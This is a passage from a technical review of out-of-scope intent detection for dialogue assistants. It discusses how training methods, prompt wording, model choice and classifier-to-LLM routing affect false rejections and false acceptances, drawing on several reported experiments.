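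Rashwan and colleagues report separate F1 scores for supported intents and unsupported requests, but these scores don't show whether DROID reduced false rejections or false acceptances, because each score combines both errors. In the score for unsupported requests, for example, false rejections lower precision and false acceptances lower recall.

### Short requests such as "weather"

OutFlip, GOLD and DROID do not deliberately produce sentences that keep a keyword but change the meaning. MASKER's keyword-only copies come closest, but they are fragments that lose the original meaning and have no new one.

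Training methods such as MASKER could also make a classifier unsure about valid short requests. Some users type a single word, such as "weather", and expect the forecast. The classifier may treat this word as a text that has lost its context, which MASKER trains it to be unsure about. Moon and colleagues argue that the uncertainty task does not harm accuracy because it affects unrealistic fragments rather than full documents. That is reasonable for reviews, but a fragment can be a complete request to an assistant.

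Short training requests make the overlap more likely. If a request has one keyword and seven other words, and MASKER hides each of the seven with a probability of 90%, it hides all seven 48% of the time, leaving only the keyword. The classifier may still be able to distinguish the masked request from a real one-word request, because only the former contains mask symbols.

How serious the effect would be depends on the training data and on the weight of the uncertainty loss. Suppose one of the 100 training requests for the weather intent is the single word "weather", and the other 99 have eight words each. Each pass then produces about 48 keyword-only copies, including one from the one-word request. If the classifier can't distinguish these copies from the real request, the probability that minimises the combined loss on them is

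$$p = \frac{1 + a/K}{1 + a}$$

where $a$ is the number of copies times $\lambda_{\text{MER}}$. With 150 intents and the published constant of 0.001, $p$ is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.70 would still accept "weather". With a constant of 0.1, $p$ would be only 0.18. If the training data had no one-word request, nothing would directly teach the classifier to accept one. A few short examples for each intent could therefore prevent much of the damage, provided that the intent really is clear from one word.

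Some keywords aren't enough to identify a supported intent. CLINC150 labels "read text" as unsupported, so the classifier should be less confident on that query. But a general rule that lowers confidence on isolated keywords would also wrongly reject "weather". The classifier has to learn which words are enough by themselves, and the same word may be enough for one assistant but not another.

Cho and colleagues' altered copies carry less of this risk because they keep the supported label and never train the classifier to be less confident about a keyword by itself. OutFlip doesn't do this either, because it replaces the keyword.

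Moon and colleagues measured accuracy only on full texts, so they did not test whether MASKER causes more false rejections of short requests. A test would need to compare how often the detector rejects supported requests of one or two words before and after MASKER training, with each threshold set to accept 95% of all supported requests. The rejection rate for short requests would need to be measured separately because, as with misspelled requests, the overall rate can hide the problem.

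## Whether large language models make the same errors

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can also give a large language model a list of intents and the user's message, and instruct it to name one intent. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used such a prompt for CLINC150, with all 150 labels and the instruction to choose exactly one. A model that follows this instruction can't reject unsupported requests.

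To let the model reject a request, the developer adds one more answer to the list of intents. The prompt in Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, lists the supported intents, gives the three preceding utterances and asks for the label "UNK" if the new utterance fits none of the intents. Other prompts add a few labelled example requests, which the model uses without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

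### The threshold in the prompt

The developer sets no numerical threshold here, but the system still has one. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and for classification it usually outputs the most probable one. If we treat each answer as a single unit, and write $\ell_k(x,w)$ for the log-probability of answer $k$ to request $x$ under the prompt wording $w$, the system accepts the request when

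$$\max_k \ell_k(x,w) - \ell_{\text{none}}(x,w) \ge 0$$

The left side is a score like the earlier ones. The wording changes this score, while the threshold stays at 0. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Request | Supported? | Mild wording | Stronger wording | Mild wording and a definition of "transfer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift a hundred bucks over to checking | yes | 1.5, accept | −0.5, reject | 1.5, accept |
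| transfer my mortgage to my new house | no | 1.0, accept | −1.0, reject | −1.0, reject |

A stronger instruction to answer "none" lowers both scores by 2, which has the same effect as raising a threshold. Defining transfers as moving money between a customer's own accounts lowers only the mortgage request's score. Real models are more complicated, since labels can take several tokens and many prompts ask for written reasoning before the answer.

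*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can affect rejection rates, although it concerns documents rather than utterances. Four language models had to sort documents into 16 categories or reject them, and all the documents were out of scope. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1%. All four models rejected the most documents when the prompt included generic definitions of the categories. The experiment did not measure how often the models rejected in-scope documents, so the definitions may have improved their judgment or only made them reject more. Since the models differed so much on the same prompts, a company that replaces its model can unintentionally change its rejection threshold.

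Developers who can read the token probabilities could add a threshold, but the same threshold would correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. Ganesh and colleagues compared each model's confidence with its accuracy on MASSIVE, the dataset of voice assistant commands. The average gap was 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 33.5 points for the slightly older Qwen2-7B-Instruct, even though the older model chose the right intent more often.

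A prompted model can also give an answer that isn't on the list, or no answer. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on MASSIVE because it used up its 20-token limit on written reasoning before reaching an answer. In a working assistant, a missing or invalid answer would probably trigger the fallback reply, a false rejection unrelated to the user's wording.

### Asking for an intent or for an outlier

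Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared two kinds of prompt in *Prompting for the Unknown*. With the implicit prompt, they asked the model which class a message belongs to and told it to answer "unknown" if unsure. With the explicit prompt, they asked only whether the message is an outlier with a different intent from the examples, so the system needs another prompt to name the intent.

The experiments used BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, with some of each dataset's intents treated as unsupported. They did not use CLINC150's own unsupported queries, so many of the unsupported requests were probably near-scope. The language models were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Phi-4 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each prompt contained the five training examples most similar to the message and an instruction to think step by step. Some versions also included five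 examples of unsupported requests.

With 20% of the intents held out, the implicit prompts had better precision, meaning that a larger share of their rejections were correct. They had better precision in nearly all of the paired comparisons. The explicit prompt without unsupported examples had the best F1 score and the best recall, so it caught the most unsupported requests. Grote and colleagues suggest that asking about outliers makes the model more likely to find one, as a higher threshold would.

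The explicit prompt's better F1 score may not carry over to a real assistant. The test sets contained all the queries from held-out intents but only 40% of those from supported intents, so roughly 38% of the test requests were unsupported. If unsupported requests were rarer, a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes, as with a numerical threshold.

The choice of examples could also reintroduce keyword reliance. A separate encoder selects the five most similar training requests, and the language model's prompt includes only their intents. If the encoder matches "I want to tell susan that the meeting has been cancelled" with five requests to cancel something, the prompt lacks the right intent, and the model should answer "unknown". Grote and colleagues did not test for this.

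### Errors that do not overlap

Grote and colleagues also trained three conventional classifiers on five examples per intent, tuned a rejection threshold for each, and compared the classifiers' majority vote with that of the language models.

| Requests | Both right | Only language models right | Only classifiers right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
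| Unsupported | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

On supported requests, the language models made about half as many errors as the classifiers (7.1% against 13.7%), counting both wrong intents and false rejections. Most of the language models' errors were ones the classifiers also made.

The language models wrongly accepted 58.0% of unsupported requests, and the classifiers wrongly accepted 62.0%. Exactly one of the two groups was wrong on 41.2% of these requests. Both were wrong on 39.4%, not far above the 36.0% expected if their errors were unrelated. The language models' rate of false acceptances is high partly because of the wording of the implicit prompt used in this comparison.

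A system that rejected a request whenever either group did would accept 39.4% of unsupported requests, but it would also reject every supported request that either group wrongly rejected. Grote and colleagues did not test such a system, though they suggest sending disagreements to a person.

They did not sort the errors by keyword, spelling or phrasing either. Two systems can make different errors for the same reason, for instance if both rely on keywords but have learned different ones. So the low overlap is not evidence that language models avoid keyword errors.

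### UDRIL

Using a large model for every message is slow and expensive, so some systems use one only for doubtful requests. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes one such system, UDRIL. It uses DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to rank the supported intents, but DistilBERT cannot reject a request. A scoring method then tries to rebuild the request's vector from patterns it learned from the training data, and the part it can't rebuild gives the uncertainty score.

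If the uncertainty score is no higher than a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's first choice. Otherwise, it sends the request to Llama 3.1-8B with descriptions of the three highest-ranked intents, and Llama selects one of them or outputs "out of scope". The researchers fine-tuned Llama on only five requests per intent. They tried thresholds of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Lower thresholds send more requests to Llama.

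On the three HINT3 datasets, UDRIL reached an average F1 score of 76.1 with the lowest threshold. A two-step method with Mistral-7B reached 75.2, Claude 3 Haiku with a prompt reached 74.5, and a conventional classifier reached 67.3. Without fine-tuning, UDRIL scored 62.8.

The paper measures efficiency by model size and the share of requests sent to the language model, but doesn't report processing times or prices. Llama 3.1-8B is much smaller than Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters and scored 73.8. But how many requests can skip the language model because the classifier is confident depends on the traffic. Most of Powerplay11's messages are out of scope, and at the lowest threshold UDRIL sent 98% of those to Llama. They alone made up two thirds of all messages.

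### Requests that are never flagged

This design is vulnerable to confident false acceptances because it keeps DistilBERT's answer whenever the uncertainty score is low. In the earlier example with one axis for the keyword and one for the context, a typical request to send a text lies at (8, 2). If this is the only stored pattern, all vectors are scaled to length 1, and the uncertainty score is the squared length of the part that can't be rebuilt from the pattern, then "How large is the text on this page", at (8, 0), scores 0.06, and "tell my sister that I'm late", at (0, 2), scores 0.94.

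With a threshold of 0.10, the system would accept the question about the page without sending it to the language model. It would send Llama the message for the sister, and the list would include the right intent if DistilBERT still ranked it in the top three. This kind of routing should therefore help more with missing keywords than with misleading ones.

The published results show how many unsupported requests went unflagged, and thus certainly counted as false acceptances.

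| Dataset | Never flagged, threshold 0.15 | Never flagged, threshold 0.05 | All false acceptances, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curekart | 30% | 4% | 25.6% |
| SOFMattress | 16% | 2% | 16.0% |
| Powerplay11 | 21% | 2% | 25.2% |

At the higher threshold, up to 30% of unsupported requests never reached the language model. At the lower threshold, nearly all reached it, but Llama wrongly accepted many of them. On Curekart, Llama's errors made up about 22 of the 25.6 percentage points of false acceptances. In UDRIL's best setting, unflagged requests account for a small part of the false acceptances. The paper does not sort either kind of error by cause, so we can't tell how many involved a keyword.

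Results on the company's own messages support the same conclusion. When Llama handled every message, it caught only 40.3% of the unsupported ones before fine-tuning and 69.8% afterwards. Its precision hardly changed, so fine-tuning did more than make it reject more messages.

DistilBERT can also cause errors on the requests that Llama decides. For "Tell fred that i don't have his guitar", Cho and colleagues' system chose the intent for finding a phone. If DistilBERT made a similar mistake and left the correct intent, "text", out of its top three, Llama could only choose a wrong intent or reject the request.

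### Conversations with several speakers

Castillo-López and colleagues tested a similar combination on conversations between three or more people. They used two datasets, MIntRec2.0, which has 30 intents and comes from television shows, and MPGT, which has eight intents and comes from visitors talking to a receptionist robot in a hospital.

BERT was trained five times on ten examples per intent. If the five resulting models gave clearly different probabilities for an utterance, it was treated as uncertain. BERT alone rejected all uncertain utterances, while the combined system sent them to a language model, which chose an intent or answered "UNK". One prompt listed all the intents. Another listed only BERT's most likely ones, enough to cover 85% of the probability. The right intent was on this shorter list slightly more than 90% of the time.

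The language model can cancel BERT's rejections but can't reject an utterance that BERT accepts, so it can reduce false rejections but not false acceptances. The published percentages for MPGT's 160 test utterances are precise enough to calculate the counts.

| System | Supported utterances rejected (of 133) | Unsupported utterances caught (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 63 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 5 | 7 |
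| BERT and DeepSeek-R1, all intents listed | 3 | 6 |
| BERT and DeepSeek-R1, short list | 4 | 9 |
| BERT and Mixtral 8×7B, all intents listed | 1 | 2 |
| BERT and Mixtral 8×7B, short list | 32 | 15 |

BERT rejected almost half of the supported utterances. With DeepSeek-R1 (a version distilled into a Llama model) and the short list, the combined system rejected only 3% of them, but it accepted 18 of the 27 unsupported utterances, while BERT accepted four. Llama 3 rejected only one unsupported utterance on its own, and none when combined with BERT and the full list.

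The length of the list acts as another hidden threshold. Shortening it made Mixtral reject 32 supported utterances instead of 1, and 15 unsupported ones instead of 2. With only 27 unsupported utterances, small differences between the systems could easily be due to chance.

The same tradeoff between errors occurred on the larger MIntRec2.0 dataset. Adding DeepSeek-R1 with a short list raised accuracy on supported utterances from 10.5% to 41.7%, but lowered the F1 score on unsupported ones from 49.4 to 29.5. Human annotators scored only 64.3% and 62.8 on these measures, so many of the utterances are hard to label even for people.

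Castillo-López and colleagues also measured how much time the combined system saved on MPGT. It took 2.24 seconds per utterance, compared with 4.04 seconds for Llama 3 alone and 0.07 seconds for five runs of BERT. The saving was limited because BERT was uncertain about 86 of the 160 utterances, which still went to Llama 3.

### Newer models and missing options

The language models in the Karlsruhe, UDRIL and multi-party experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates don't apply to current models. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the hardest of three groups of intent and routing tasks, Sol scored 82 out of 100 and Luna 81. The best of the smaller, faster decision models, KnowLine-31B, scored 78. Like the two models that Brom tested with typos, these decision models return a probability for each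 option without writing any reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models detect when no option is correct. They showed each question once with its correct option and once without it, and compared the model's estimates, across the two versions, of the probability that a correct option was present. In intent classification, removing the correct option resembles testing on held-out intents, because similar intents stay on the list.

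The 18 faster models scored from near chance to about 0.8 (equivalent to an AUROC of 90%) on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kev-27B, Jev 1.14 and JevAny-27B all did better on this test than the four faster models with the highest overall performance scores. How well a model chooses the right option is therefore a poor guide to how well it notices that the right option is missing. Li and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-6 Sol or Luna, so those models' high scores on intent tasks do not show how well they would reject a near-scope request.

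Other evidence from 2026 leaves the same gap. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) found that near-scope inputs were much harder to reject than unrelated ones, with a sharp drop on CLINC150 for a 2-billion-parameter model. But its detector uses features from inside the model rather than a prompt. Löwe and Silcock's check of CLINC150 used a language model that worked from category descriptions, but few of that dataset's unsupported queries seem to be near-scope.

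### Keywords in the names of intents

A search of work through 2026 found no test of whether current language models accept unsupported requests because of a misleading keyword. There is reason to expect some such errors, because a model prompted without examples or descriptions is given only the intent's name, and the words in that name may mislead it as keywords in training data mislead a trained classifier. For example, the label "text" does not show whether the intent covers "read text", while the description "send a text message to someone" shows that it does not.

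Ganesh and colleagues found an error that may be related when they tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on MASSIVE, giving the models only the names of the intents. For 21 of the models, the most common error was classifying a request to play music as a question about music. The researchers attribute this to overlapping or poorly defined labels and suggest adding definitions to the prompt. Both intent names contain the word "music", but the researchers did not rename the intents to test whether the shared word mattered.

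### Typos in prompted models

The same experiment measured the effect of typos by randomly substituting, inserting or deleting letters in 500 MASSIVE requests. Among the 28 models with more than 30% accuracy on clean requests, accuracy fell by widely varying amounts.

| Model | Accuracy lost to typos, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 |
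| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for messages with many typos. Typos lowered its accuracy from 62.4% to about 61%, and lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's from 71.8% to about 60%. Despite its smaller loss, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was only about one percentage point more accurate on requests with typos. The researchers generated only one set of typos, so another set might change the ranking.

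Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the requests to lowercase changed no model's accuracy, probably because the text was already lowercase.

These results show that a large language model can still misread a misspelled request, but the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are much smaller than GPT-6. The results also do not measure false rejections, because the prompts had no "none" option. Adding "if unsure, answer unknown" to the prompt could turn some misclassifications into rejections, but it could also make the model reject misspelled requests it would otherwise classify correctly.
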